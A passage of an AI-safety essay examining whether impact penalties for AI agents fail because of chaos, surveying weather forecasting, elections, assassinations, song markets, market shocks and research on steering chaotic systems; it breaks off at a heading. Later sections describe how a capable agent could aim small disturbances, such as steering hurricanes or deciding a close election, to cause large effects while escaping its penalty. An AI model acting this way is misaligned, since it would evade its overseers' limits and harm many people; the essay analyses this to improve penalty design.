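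Newer models have not clearly done better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four that produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones as they should, but the models did not reproduce the fast early growth well. The test was less direct than Selz and Craig's because it used each model's ordinary spread of forecasts. In three of the models, the small-scale errors were already about as large as they could get. The clearest failure was the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, whose small-scale errors started more than ten times weaker and still did not grow.

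The nearest thing to an exception is Pangu-Weather, an old model used in a new way. It has four versions, which step the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the one-hour version continuously and saw tiny errors grow very fast, and faster the smaller they were. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this error growth is the real butterfly effect, and it was not always fastest where it rained.

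They blame the coarse-graining of the training data, which leaves out small and fast motions. To test this, they trained 12 identical neural networks on a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of small disturbances, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

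An agent that predicted the weather with a model like Pangu-Weather would greatly underestimate how soon its waste heat changes the weather. If someone then gave the agent a more physical model, a penalty based on expected distance would saturate. Lindner and colleagues had also warned that an advanced system might refine a coarse description of the world to predict better. The toy atmosphere makes this less of a worry, because the coarse description predicted better there, at least for large-scale weather, and the agent would have had a reason to keep it.

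### Whether a butterfly is big enough

Palmer's article led to an exchange of letters in *Physics Today*. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, replied that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. Pielke later told Campbell that the answer was "a categorical NO". A wingbeat is so small that friction between air molecules dominates and turns the motion into heat.

Palmer (2024) replied that this argument was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the real butterfly effect. He also cited Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), who report in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* that the random jostling of molecules can affect the largest eddies by the time those eddies have turned over a few times. If so, friction would not remove the butterfly's influence, because the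 heat from friction also changes how molecules move. But their simulation used a shell model, which replaces the full fluid with a few numbers for each size of eddy, so the result is only suggestive about the real atmosphere.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pielke and colleagues distinguish the claim that a flap causes a tornado from sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and they reject the claim about the tornado. A state-difference measure saturates if the weather would have been different without the flap, whether or not anyone would call the flap a cause.

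A butterfly's effect on the weather is also harder to establish than that of most AI systems. A data centre gives off megawatts of heat and warms a plume of air many metres across, far above the scale at which molecular friction damps out motion. Pielke and colleagues could be entirely right about insects without making a penalty on a large AI system workable. Their argument is stronger for a single small device, though even then the agent could change people's timing directly by making someone wait.

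### Forecasting the odds

Climate can be forecast decades ahead, even though forecasts of daily weather fail after a few weeks. A weather forecast predicts a state, such as the temperature in Chicago next Tuesday, while a climate forecast predicts a distribution, such as how often Chicago will have days above 35 °C in the 2050s. According to *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), climate models are chaotic over short periods, but their long-term trends follow slow, predictable changes in ocean, land and ice.

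Weather forecasters use an ensemble, a set of typically about 50 runs of a forecast model from slightly different starting points. When the runs stay close together, the forecaster can predict roughly a single state. When they spread out, the forecaster can give only probabilities. Palmer describes how relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, whereas some now send supplies once the forecast probability passes a threshold they chose beforehand.

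At timescales between those of weather and climate, only averages are predictable. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) reports low but some skill in forecasting one- or two-week averages four to six weeks ahead. Further ahead, the model runs look like days drawn at random from the records for that season. A butterfly-sized change to the starting conditions would then alter every run but not the overall spread.

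An agent could estimate Armstrong and Levinstein's kind of penalty by comparing two ensembles, one in which it acts and one in which it does not, but both would need to be large. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening whether or not the agent acts. With 50 runs in each ensemble, luck alone would make the two estimates differ by about 0.08 on average, so a harmless act would seem to have an impact. With 5,000 runs in each, the average difference would be about 0.008. Chen and colleagues note that AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, which makes ensembles of that size much more practical.

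### A storm that depends on a wingbeat

In a 1972 talk, Lorenz proposed that tiny disturbances may change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, but do not change how often they occur over the years. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park explains how both claims can be true.

Park, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, relies on a property called mixing. A drop of ink in a glass of water stretches into finer and finer threads until every spoonful contains the same share of ink, wherever the drop went in. In a mixing system, the same happens to any range of starting states. If A is an event now and B is a possible event at a later time t, then

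P(B at time t | A now) → P(B) as t grows

The left side is the probability of B given A, and the right side is the ordinary long-run probability of B. After enough time, knowing about A doesn't help predict B.

Now let B be a tornado in a certain Texas county on a given day, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings a month earlier. Suppose the butterfly flaps and a tornado strikes. If the butterfly had stayed still and everything else had been the same, the weather that day would in effect have been a new random draw, and the chance of a tornado would again have been only 1 in 1,000. So this tornado almost certainly would not have happened without the flap. It depends counterfactually on the flap, although the flap did not make a tornado any more likely. It depends in the same way on countless other small disturbances, such as other flaps, sneezes and running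 computers.

Park pictures all the slightly different ways the butterfly could flap as points on a cookie, with sprinkles on the points that lead to a tornado. A second cookie holds all the ways of not flapping. The sprinkles are tiny and equally dense on both cookies, so whether the butterfly flaps does not affect the odds of a tornado. Deliberately steering a storm would require the ability to pick out a single sprinkle.

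Philosophers' theories of causation differ on whether the flap causes the tornado, and Park argues that the everyday idea of a cause is too vague to settle it. Designers of impact penalties don't need to answer that question, but they have to choose which kind of dependence to penalize. An expected distance between worlds measures counterfactual dependence, while a difference between forecasts measures changes in probability, which mixing drives towards zero.

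Mixing is an idealization. Park sets aside several complications of real weather, including that the atmosphere is not a closed system. The formula is exact only after infinite time, and it assumes that the system has a single long-run distribution, which the disturbance does not change.

### When a small push changes the odds

The first exception is the period before mixing has taken effect. An act that noticeably changes tomorrow's weather changes tomorrow's forecast too. How long this period lasts depends on the state of the atmosphere. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's 1963 model, whose path loops around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. From some starting points, a small uncertainty hardly grows for a while, but from others, midway between the lobes, it soon becomes impossible to predict which lobe the path will enter.

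A very small act would rarely change a forecast even during this period, because there is so much else that forecasters don't know. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of forecast error only if uncertainties about initial conditions fell to about 10% of their present size. An agent with far better instruments could detect effects that today's forecasters cannot, so its penalty would rise.

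A disturbance that continues can change long-run statistics. Palmer shows that adding a little noise to the 1963 model at every step makes the path stay longer in each lobe, because the noise disrupts its passage from one to the other. A single nudge would not have changed how long the path stays in each lobe on average. Greenhouse gases also act on the climate persistently, although each tonne has a tiny effect. An agent that burns fuel for years would affect the climate in this way, as a power station does. A penalty based on comparing forecasts would count this kind of change, as it should.

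The third exception is a tipping point, where a system can settle into either of two lasting conditions and a small push decides which. *Does butterfly affect?*, a post on an online forum, uses the example of very pure water that is still liquid below its freezing point. A single speck of dust can turn the whole pot to ice. A commenter correctly objected that this is not chaos. In a chaotic system, the next speck could undo what the last one did, whereas here the water stays frozen.

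How much one speck matters depends on how often others fall in. If specks fall into the pot at random about once a minute, adding one brings the freezing forward by a minute on average, or by a century if they fall in about once a century. The climate may have similar tipping points. For example, ice reflects sunlight, so a planet with a lot of ice tends to stay cold, while one with little ice can stay warm under the same sun. If the climate were close to a tipping point and nothing else was likely to push it over, one modest act could change the distribution of weather for thousands of years.

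A penalty on the difference between forecasts would reflect this only to the extent that the agent expected it. Suppose the agent knows so little about the boundary that it gives a certain way of cooling the data centre a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an ice age. If nothing else in the forecast changes, the summed difference between the forecasts is 0.001. Normal cooling had a difference of 0.01 in the earlier example, so the agent would rate the method that risks an ice age as having a tenth of the impact of normal cooling.

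## Whether small disturbances change elections, markets and history

Most of the variables on Armstrong's list, such as GDP, ticket prices and share prices, concern people rather than weather. No law of physics guarantees them a predictable long-run average like the climate's. Historians can observe only one course of events, so the best evidence comes from cases where chance had a measurable effect on the outcome, or where researchers could run the same events several times.

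### Elections

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 5.8 million cast there for him and Al Gore.

In Palm Beach County, the elections supervisor had split the candidates' names into two columns so that the type could be larger. Voters punched a hole in a strip between the columns. Gore's name was second on the left, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate whose name was first on the right. People called this layout the butterfly ballot because the columns looked like wings.

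Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, estimated how many people punched the wrong hole. Absentee voters in the county used an ordinary ballot, so the researchers compared their votes with those cast on election day. Among people who chose the Democratic candidate for the Senate, 1.7 in 1,000 absentee voters also chose Buchanan, compared with 10.2 in 1,000 election-day voters. Applying the difference of 8.5 in 1,000 to the Democrat's roughly 270,000 election-day votes gives about 2,300 mistaken votes. Nearly 90% of the absentee voters in this group supported Gore, so Gore probably lost at least 2,000 votes because of the ballot.

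In every other Florida county, Buchanan's share was about the same on absentee and election-day ballots, which suggests that absentee voters didn't simply like him less. Even if all the other mistaken votes had been meant for Bush, Gore would have won the state by more than 1,100 votes with a clearer ballot.

The ballot changed who won but hardly changed the vote shares, since 2,000 votes is about 0.03% of the total. It would also have barely changed a forecast made before the election. Suppose a forecaster thought the race was even, with a standard deviation of three percentage points in the margin, or about 175,000 votes. Taking 2,000 votes from Gore would lower his chance of winning by about half a percentage point. A penalty on the difference between forecasts of the winner would be about 0.005, whereas a penalty on the difference between outcomes would include the change of president.

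However, the ballot's effect had a predictable direction, unlike a wingbeat's. Anyone who noticed the problem with the second hole could have worked out which candidate would lose votes. An agent that knew this and had very accurate polls would forecast a much larger effect, just as it would if it could predict the vote of the person whose breakfast it was making.

Rain links the butterfly effect to elections more directly. Gomez, Hansford and Krause (2007), in *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain*, studied the 14 presidential elections from 1948 to 2000, using records from more than 22,000 weather stations. They estimated that an inch of rain reduced turnout by just under 1% and that bad weather helped Republicans. They then simulated each election twice, once with no rain or snow anywhere and once with every county getting its worst weather from the 14 election days. Al Gore won Florida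 and the presidency in 2000 in the dry simulation, and Richard Nixon beat John F. Kennedy in 1960 in the bad-weather simulation.

Gomez and colleagues found no other changes of president. However, David Henderson pointed out in a comment on Econlib (2011) that Gerald Ford gained 43 electoral votes in the study's worst-weather simulation of 1976, which, if the figure is right, would have been enough to beat Jimmy Carter. The simulation combines each county's worst weather from half a century, so it is far more extreme than any real election day. If even this simulation changes only one or two results out of 14, election-day weather rarely decides who becomes president.

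The finding about turnout has held up fairly well, but it is less certain than the original study suggested. Neighbouring counties usually get rain together, so they do not provide independent evidence. Cooperman (2017) accounted for this by using real rainfall patterns from other dates, and found a wider margin of error than the usual methods give.

In *When the election rains out and how bad weather excludes marginal voters* (2023), Damsbo-Svendsen and Hansen reviewed 34 studies from several countries, most of which found that rain lowers turnout. The simple average was a fall of about 0.8 percentage points per centimetre of rain. Weighting by precision gave almost zero, because two very precise studies had found tiny increases. Leaving those two out gave a fall of about 0.4 points, which they consider the best estimate. In their own study, which used the voting records of almost the whole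 Danish electorate, turnout fell by 0.95 points per centimetre, though light rain made no real difference.

Voting rules can also make an election less sensitive to the weather, because a storm on one day matters less when people can vote over several weeks. *Bad weather dampens Election Day turnout*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a study of North Carolina by Nick Turner, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Rain reduced voting on election day by about one percentage point, but more people then voted early or by absentee ballot at the next election.

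### Leaders

On 8 November 1939, fog made Adolf Hitler return from Munich to Berlin by train instead of by plane, so he finished a speech early. A bomb hidden behind the speaker's platform exploded 13 minutes after he left. The next six years would probably have gone quite differently if the sky had been clear, but a single case cannot show how much leaders matter in general.

Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss*, looked for an answer in assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. People try to kill leaders more often in troubled times, so the attempts are not random. But once an assassin has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Jones and Olken therefore compared what happened after successful and failed attempts. Attackers used their weapons in about 250 cases and killed the leader in 59 of them.

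Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on a country's institutions. The effects on war were less clear. Killing a leader seemed to intensify small conflicts and may have ended some larger wars sooner.

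The figure of 13 points is uncertain because it rests on only 59 deaths, and it averages very different countries. Still, it is strong evidence against the view that only broad social forces matter, because those forces were similar whether or not the leader was killed. In an earlier study of leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, the same two economists found that a change of leader could alter a country's economic growth, especially in autocracies. Accidents can therefore sometimes affect national GDP, one of the variables Armstrong suggested.

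These results also show why a penalty should include variables close to the event. Suppose an agent makes sure that a shot at an autocrat hits. About a quarter of the attacks killed the leader, so this raises the probability of death from 0.24 to 1. By Jones and Olken's estimate, it raises the probability of a move to democracy by only 0.76 × 0.13, or about 0.10. A penalty that tracked only the form of government would be about 0.10, while one that also tracked whether the leader was alive would be at least 0.76. If the agent had instead delayed the leader's car for a few seconds without knowing about the attack, its forecasts of the leader's survival and the form of government would not have changed, although the delay might have decided whether the leader lived.

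### Hit songs

Real history happens only once, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran eight versions of the same music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their experiment, known as Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

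Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who could not see the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still made some difference, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

But in all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who could not see the counts, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. The same was true of all eight worlds in a second version of the experiment, where the site listed songs in order of popularity. That ordering made the results more unequal and harder to predict. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed the unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners.

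How unequal the chart would be was predictable, as climate is, even though the top song was as hard to predict as distant weather. An agent that downloaded one extra song on the first day might have changed the final chart without changing how unequal it was likely to be.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested a much larger disturbance by showing 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. So a strong enough preference can undo even a deliberate manipulation, but when people like songs about equally well, there is no such preference to restore the old ranking.

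Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also affect people's choices. If so, real hits are even harder to predict than those in the experiment. But chance can easily affect which songs succeed, because people lose little by choosing one unknown song over another. The results may not carry over to choices where a mistake does more harm.

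### Market shocks

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. According to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013), the Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%, and then quickly recovered. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the companies in the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

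In April 2025, a false report that President Trump would pause most of his new tariffs had an even larger effect. Share prices swung 8% in about half an hour, apparently because one person had misinterpreted an official's remark (Axios, *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report*, 2025).

The index returned to its earlier level after the false tweet because traders could check the story. Once they knew that the president was unhurt, they had no reason to value companies differently from an hour before. But people who had sold at the bottom did not get their money back, so the tweet still changed how wealth was distributed among traders.

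Prices can take longer to correct. In September 2008, a six-year-old article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company reappeared online, and investors mistook it for news. The company's shares fell by as much as 76% within minutes and ended the day down 11.2%, although by then anyone could find out that the story was false. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise*, used the overall stock market, other airlines and the oil price to estimate what the shares would have been worth without the mistake. They found that the price took about a week to return to that level. They tested several explanations for the delay and found no evidence for any of them.

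False news may also affect the wider economy. Assenza, Collard and colleagues (2024), in *From Buzz to Bust*, used statements that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact rated between 2007 and 2022. They estimated that false news about technology increased uncertainty, raised unemployment and reduced industrial production in the United States. False news about taxes and petrol prices had similar effects. They detected no effects from false news about the labour market, government finances or financial regulation.

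In one version of the study's model, false technology news explained about 60% of the variation in unemployment and industrial production after three months. I find this hard to believe, because the measure relies on only a few fact-checked statements about technology in a typical month. The study is some evidence that rumours can have effects beyond the stock market, but it does not compare what happened after a particular rumour with what would have happened without it.

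Even a permanent change in a share price soon becomes hard to detect in a forecast. Suppose an index moves up or down by about 1% on a typical day, and each day's change is independent of the last. The standard deviation of a forecast is then 1% for tomorrow and about 16% for a year from now. If an agent permanently raises the index by 1%, the summed difference between the forecasts with and without its action is about 0.38 for tomorrow but only 0.025 for a year from now. The agent's effect is the same size on both dates, but by the later date it is small compared with the range of likely outcomes. A penalty that looks only at distant dates would miss most of what an agent does to markets.

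### The dispute over historical contingency

Historians and philosophers have long disagreed about how much of history could easily have gone differently. An event is contingent in this sense if small changes beforehand would have prevented it. Those who emphasize convergence think many different starting points would have led to much the same result.

The historian Niall Ferguson defended the study of alternatives to what happened in *Virtual History* (1997). He objected to treating the actual outcome as the only possible one, since people at the time did not know what would happen and often took other outcomes seriously. To avoid idle speculation, he proposed considering only alternatives that people at the time had written down. This rule would allow outcomes described in the wartime plans of governments that expected to lose, but not Napoleon inventing the aeroplane.

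In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr accepted that accidents have effects but thought historians should concentrate on causes that also apply elsewhere. In Carr's example, a driver who has drunk too much, in a car with bad brakes, kills a man named Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes, so he would have lived if he had not been a smoker. But Carr thought it would be silly to blame the death on smoking, because persuading pedestrians to give up cigarettes would not prevent other road deaths the way reducing drunk driving would.

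Carr and Ferguson can both be right about the same accident. Robinson's death depended on his wish for a cigarette, just as Park's tornado depended on the butterfly. Drink and bad brakes, unlike cigarettes, make such deaths more likely. Under Carr's rule, historians look for causes that change the odds, and comparing forecasts measures the same kind of change. The rule does not show that what happened was inevitable.

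The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treats contingency as a matter of degree that depends on how one describes an event. A war between two hostile powers might have been very likely, even if a war that began on a particular day after a particular murder was not. This is coarse-graining applied to history, and it removes part of the disagreement, because someone who says a war was bound to happen and someone who says it could easily have been avoided may be describing it at different levels of detail.

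The rest of the disagreement is about facts. The best evidence that history converges despite small disturbances comes from technology. Several societies developed farming independently, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If one inventor had died young, another would probably have produced something similar soon. Novels are different, since nobody else would have written *The Brothers Karamazov* if Dostoyevsky had never been born.

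A small change in the date of a discovery can have large effects. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, less than a year before the Second World War began. Somebody would almost certainly have discovered it eventually, but a discovery five years earlier or later could have changed which country had nuclear weapons first and whether anyone used them in that war.

Both sides also tend to choose examples that suit them. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out ideas that only one person ever had, and a list of narrow escapes leaves out the many accidents that changed nothing. The studies of elections and assassinations are more informative because they include every case of a certain kind, whether or not chance mattered.

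### Which variables are stable

| Area | Sensitive to small disturbances | More stable | Period the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Winner of a very close race | Turnout and vote shares | One election |
| Leaders | Form of government in an autocracy | Form of government in a democracy | About ten years |
| Songs | Which songs become hits | How unequal their success is | One experiment |
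| Markets | Which traders gain or lose | Share prices after a false report | Minutes to about a week |

None of these studies shows that a variable stays stable for a century. A stable vote share depends on having the same parties and candidates, and over a few generations small disturbances would change who was alive to lead those parties. Over such long periods, the features most likely to stay stable are very broad ones, such as whether societies develop farming or electricity, but the evidence that they are stable is much weaker than the evidence for turnout.

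A penalty that compared outcomes would have to use only the variables in the third column, because almost any act could eventually change those in the second. But the agent could then decide a close election or topple an autocrat with little or no penalty. Armstrong's early remark that it hardly matters who the next US president is makes sense when the alternative is a universe full of paperclips, but it is a poor reason to let an agent choose the president.

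A penalty that compares forecasts can include both columns, since unpredictable effects on a close race add nothing to it. If the agent finds a ballot design that would take 2,000 votes from one candidate, and knows the race is close enough for this to matter, the forecast of the winner changes a lot while the forecast of turnout stays the same. The designer should also ask for forecasts at several dates, from the next day to decades ahead, because a market shock may be visible only in the first few days and a change of government only after several years.

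## Whether a capable agent could steer through chaos

A penalty that compares forecasts leaves out any effects the agent cannot foresee. This seems harmless for people, who cannot tell which storms their small movements cause or prevent. But an agent that predicts better than people do might deliberately choose a small disturbance that chaos would amplify into a large outcome it wants. If this is possible, and the penalty treats the results as ordinary butterfly effects, the agent could do enormous damage and receive almost no penalty.

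### Aimed hurricanes

Krakovna worried that AI systems, unlike people, could cause butterfly effects on purpose, and could channel their impact through them if the penalty ignored them. She was replying to Filan's argument that the butterfly effect makes impact hard to define. She saw two ways around that problem, but because of this worry she was not sure designers should want either. Designers could work out which effects are butterfly effects and include them in the baseline, as if they would have happened anyway. Or they could measure impact with a weak model of the world, similar to a person's. A person can tell apart two worlds that contain different strangers, but cannot predict that taking a new route to work will replace one stranger with the other.

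Filan's list of test cases includes an example based on one of Arbital's. An agent has to cool a data centre on a planet where almost any act changes the paths of hurricanes. If it cools the building normally, the hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. The agent could instead aim them at industrial nations, which would then emit less of the greenhouse gas that makes the data centre hard to cool. The number of hurricanes is about the same under both plans, and both completely rearrange the air. A good penalty has to allow normal cooling and prevent the attack.

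### Using chaos for control

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how small adjustments can make a chaotic system behave regularly. A chaotic system keeps passing near cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed on one exactly. The controller chooses a cycle, waits until the system comes close to it, and then keeps the system there by slightly changing one of its settings.

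In the logistic map, the simplest such cycle is the single value 0.75, which the map returns unchanged. A path at 0.751 would normally go to 0.748 and then 0.754, because each step doubles its distance from 0.75. If the controller can change the 4 in the rule, raising it to 4.0107 for one step sends the path almost exactly to 0.75, and much smaller corrections then keep the path there.

The drawback is that the controller must wait for the path to come close to 0.75. If it can change the 4 by at most 0.01, it can catch only values within about 0.0009 of 0.75, and a typical path takes about 700 steps to reach one. Lowering the limit to 0.001 makes the wait ten times as long. For the two-variable map that Ott and colleagues tested, their formula implies that the same tenfold reduction makes the wait about 15 times as long. The controller still works under weak noise, but stronger noise sometimes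 knocks the path out of its cycle, and the controller has to wait again.

The method works without equations for the system, given enough measurements of its past behaviour. Within months, experimenters had used it to hold a physical system in either of two cycles and switch between them at will.

Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait for a chaotic system to reach a chosen target by using the system's sensitivity to small changes. In the logistic map, changing x by up to 10⁻⁷ can bring it close to almost any target by step 23. But to land within 0.01 of the target, the controller has to know the starting value to within about 10⁻⁹, some 80 times finer than the largest of those changes. It needs much less precision if it measures x again along the way and corrects the course.

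Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested this kind of repeated correction. They used Lorenz's 1963 model, whose path normally circles one lobe a few times before crossing to the other, and tried to keep the path in one lobe. One computer run of the model stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of that run, about nine times per loop, and used them to make three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast crossed to the other lobe, the controller used the difference between that forecast and one that stayed to choose the direction of its pushes.

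Pushes about 3% as large as the measurement error were enough, but random pushes did not work. Each trial lasted more than 100 loops, although the most successful forecasts reached only about four loops ahead. Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* reports a success rate of 80% or more when the forecasts reached far enough. The controller rarely succeeded when they reached less than 2.5 loops ahead.

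*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that smaller pushes are enough in the same model when the controller plans further ahead. An agent with better forecasts could therefore steer with disturbances that would be harder for anyone else to notice. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) reports using small pushes to prevent extreme events in another of Lorenz's simplified models, again with incomplete and noisy measurements. Real weather has far more variables than either model.

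### Changing simulated storms

In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther to try to weaken it. The American experiments that followed, known as Project Stormfury, lasted two decades but never confirmed a reliable effect. Japan now has a research programme that aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

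Attempts in computer simulations have had more success. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues searched for small temperature changes that would reduce wind damage from two 1992 hurricanes, Iniki and Andrew. In the Iniki simulation, the winds dropped to about the threshold for damage after six hours, as intended, then quickly strengthened again. Hoffman and colleagues called the energy required "enormous", but in early tests, halving the model's grid spacing cut it by more than half because finer changes could be better targeted.

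That study treated the unaltered simulation as reality, so its controller had a perfect forecast of what would happen without intervention. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) criticize this approach for assuming unlimited foresight. Their own controller estimated the state of a simulated cyclone from measurements and used imperfect one-hour forecasts. Every hour for three days, it chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea.

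The cyclone weakened in five of the six versions tested, and the one that failed confined the changes to the smallest area. The controller could work on less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, mostly about 250 km from the storm's centre, whereas an earlier study of cooling the ocean estimated that around 100,000 square kilometres would be needed. But the controller had to remove about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air there, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%.

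*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of aiming a small change at a chosen outcome. In September 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic and reached Nova Scotia. Hakim and Agrawal looked for a small change in the weather two days earlier that would have made Fiona resemble Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US coast in 2012. They used the weather model NeuralGCM to calculate how changes in the starting conditions would affect the pressure near Sandy's landfall point 48 hours later. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly in the most effective direction and ran the forecast again, repeating this 1,000 times with a penalty on large changes.

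In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's central pressure fell from 987 to 976 hectopascals (hPa), and the storm ended near Nova Scotia. In the altered forecast, the pressure started at 979 hPa, and the storm turned sharply west and reached the target with a pressure of 919 hPa. Lower pressure generally means a stronger storm, and Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa. The method also produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes. For two of them, Humberto and Maria, the altered and unaltered forecasts started with the same central pressure to the nearest hPa, but the altered forecasts ended with pressures 48 and 59 hPa lower.

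Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the altered storm. A designer can therefore predict little about a disturbance's effect from its size, since an aimed change and a random one can be equally large.

Even so, the changes were small only by the standards of weather. Lowering the pressure by 8 hPa across one box of the model's grid would require removing about 7 billion tonnes of air from above it. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a trough in the jet stream (a dip in the high-altitude winds) that merged with the storm. While the storm was rapidly strengthening, the air in that trough was about as cold as had ever been recorded there for that date and hour.

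Hakim and Agrawal think the main weakness is the model's coarse grid, whose boxes are about 300 km wide and cannot represent the hurricane's core. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM, starting from the same altered conditions, produced similar storms of 927 and 929 hPa, but nobody had yet repeated the test in a detailed physics-based model. The study gives no probability for such a storm. Because NeuralGCM does not reproduce realistic growth of tiny disturbances, the result cannot show whether an agent could create the required changes with something as small as waste heat.

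### What steering real weather would take

An agent would first need to know the current weather in great detail. Sawada and colleagues gave their controller wind, temperature and humidity readings from every second point of the grid in each direction. The readings covered about a million locations every hour for one storm and its surroundings, with wind speeds accurate to about 0.1 metres per second. No existing network measures the air over an ocean in this much detail.

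The agent would also need a model accurate enough for its pushes to work in the real atmosphere. A search like Hakim and Agrawal's selects changes that work in the model, which can include changes that work only because the model is wrong. To check for this, Hoffman and colleagues tested their changes in a simulation with a grid three times finer and better physics. The changes still weakened the storm, but both simulations came from the same family of models.

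Every other computer, vehicle and sneeze also affects the later weather, so an agent that pushed only once would have to predict their combined effect. As Christiano's XOR example showed, a little uncertainty about each disturbance is enough to make the effect of any one unpredictable. The agent could instead keep correcting the weather in one region, but disturbances would continue to arrive from outside.

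Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimates how long such regional control can last:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)e_in / (b·e_out)]

T is the time before the gap between the actual and the wanted weather in the region grows back to its initial size. The initial gap is e_in inside the region and e_out outside it. The gap outside grows at the rate λ, while the controller shrinks the gap inside at the rate γ. The number b measures how strongly the weather outside affects the region. Because of the logarithm, making a strong controller ten times stronger extends control by only about 3.3 doubling times of the outside gap, or a little over three days if that gap doubles once a day.

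Sawada tested this with a simple chaotic equation on a square grid. A controller that acted strongly enough throughout the square could keep the system on the desired path. When it acted only in a region covering 0.4% of the area, it soon lost control there. Control lasted longer if the desired path differed from the natural one mainly inside that region. So weakening an isolated storm should be easier than rearranging a continent's weather.

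Researchers disagree about how far control can outlast prediction. *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (Miyoshi, 2026) presents a theory for controlling chaotic systems beyond the limit of predictability. Forecasters already use measurements to pull a computer model towards the real atmosphere. Miyoshi proposes the reverse, using small interventions to pull the real atmosphere towards a simulation in which, for example, a typhoon does no damage. RIKEN (2026), the Japanese research institute where Miyoshi works, expects control to become much easier once the atmosphere matches the simulation. Sawada objects that forecasters make large changes throughout the model to keep it close to reality, and nobody could make such changes to the whole atmosphere. Sawada's objection seems decisive for global weather, but it doesn't rule out short-lived control of a single storm.

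AI Impacts argues more generally that no intelligence could plan a chain of events whose outcome depends on a chaotic system that nobody can predict. Its article considers a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which eventually leads to nanofactories capable of killing everyone. AI Impacts argues that the outcome would depend on such a system somewhere along the way. Even a perfect copy of a person's brain might stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the brain's activity is chaotic.

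This argument is strong against plans that depend on a single remark or push, but weaker against an agent that keeps watching and correcting. AI Impacts accepts that people could partly control the weather by adjusting their inputs daily. A capable agent would also look for predictable routes to its goal, much as a good pinball player can aim for the less chaotic parts of the board. It might find such routes more easily in a close election than in the atmosphere.

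### When a penalty misses steering

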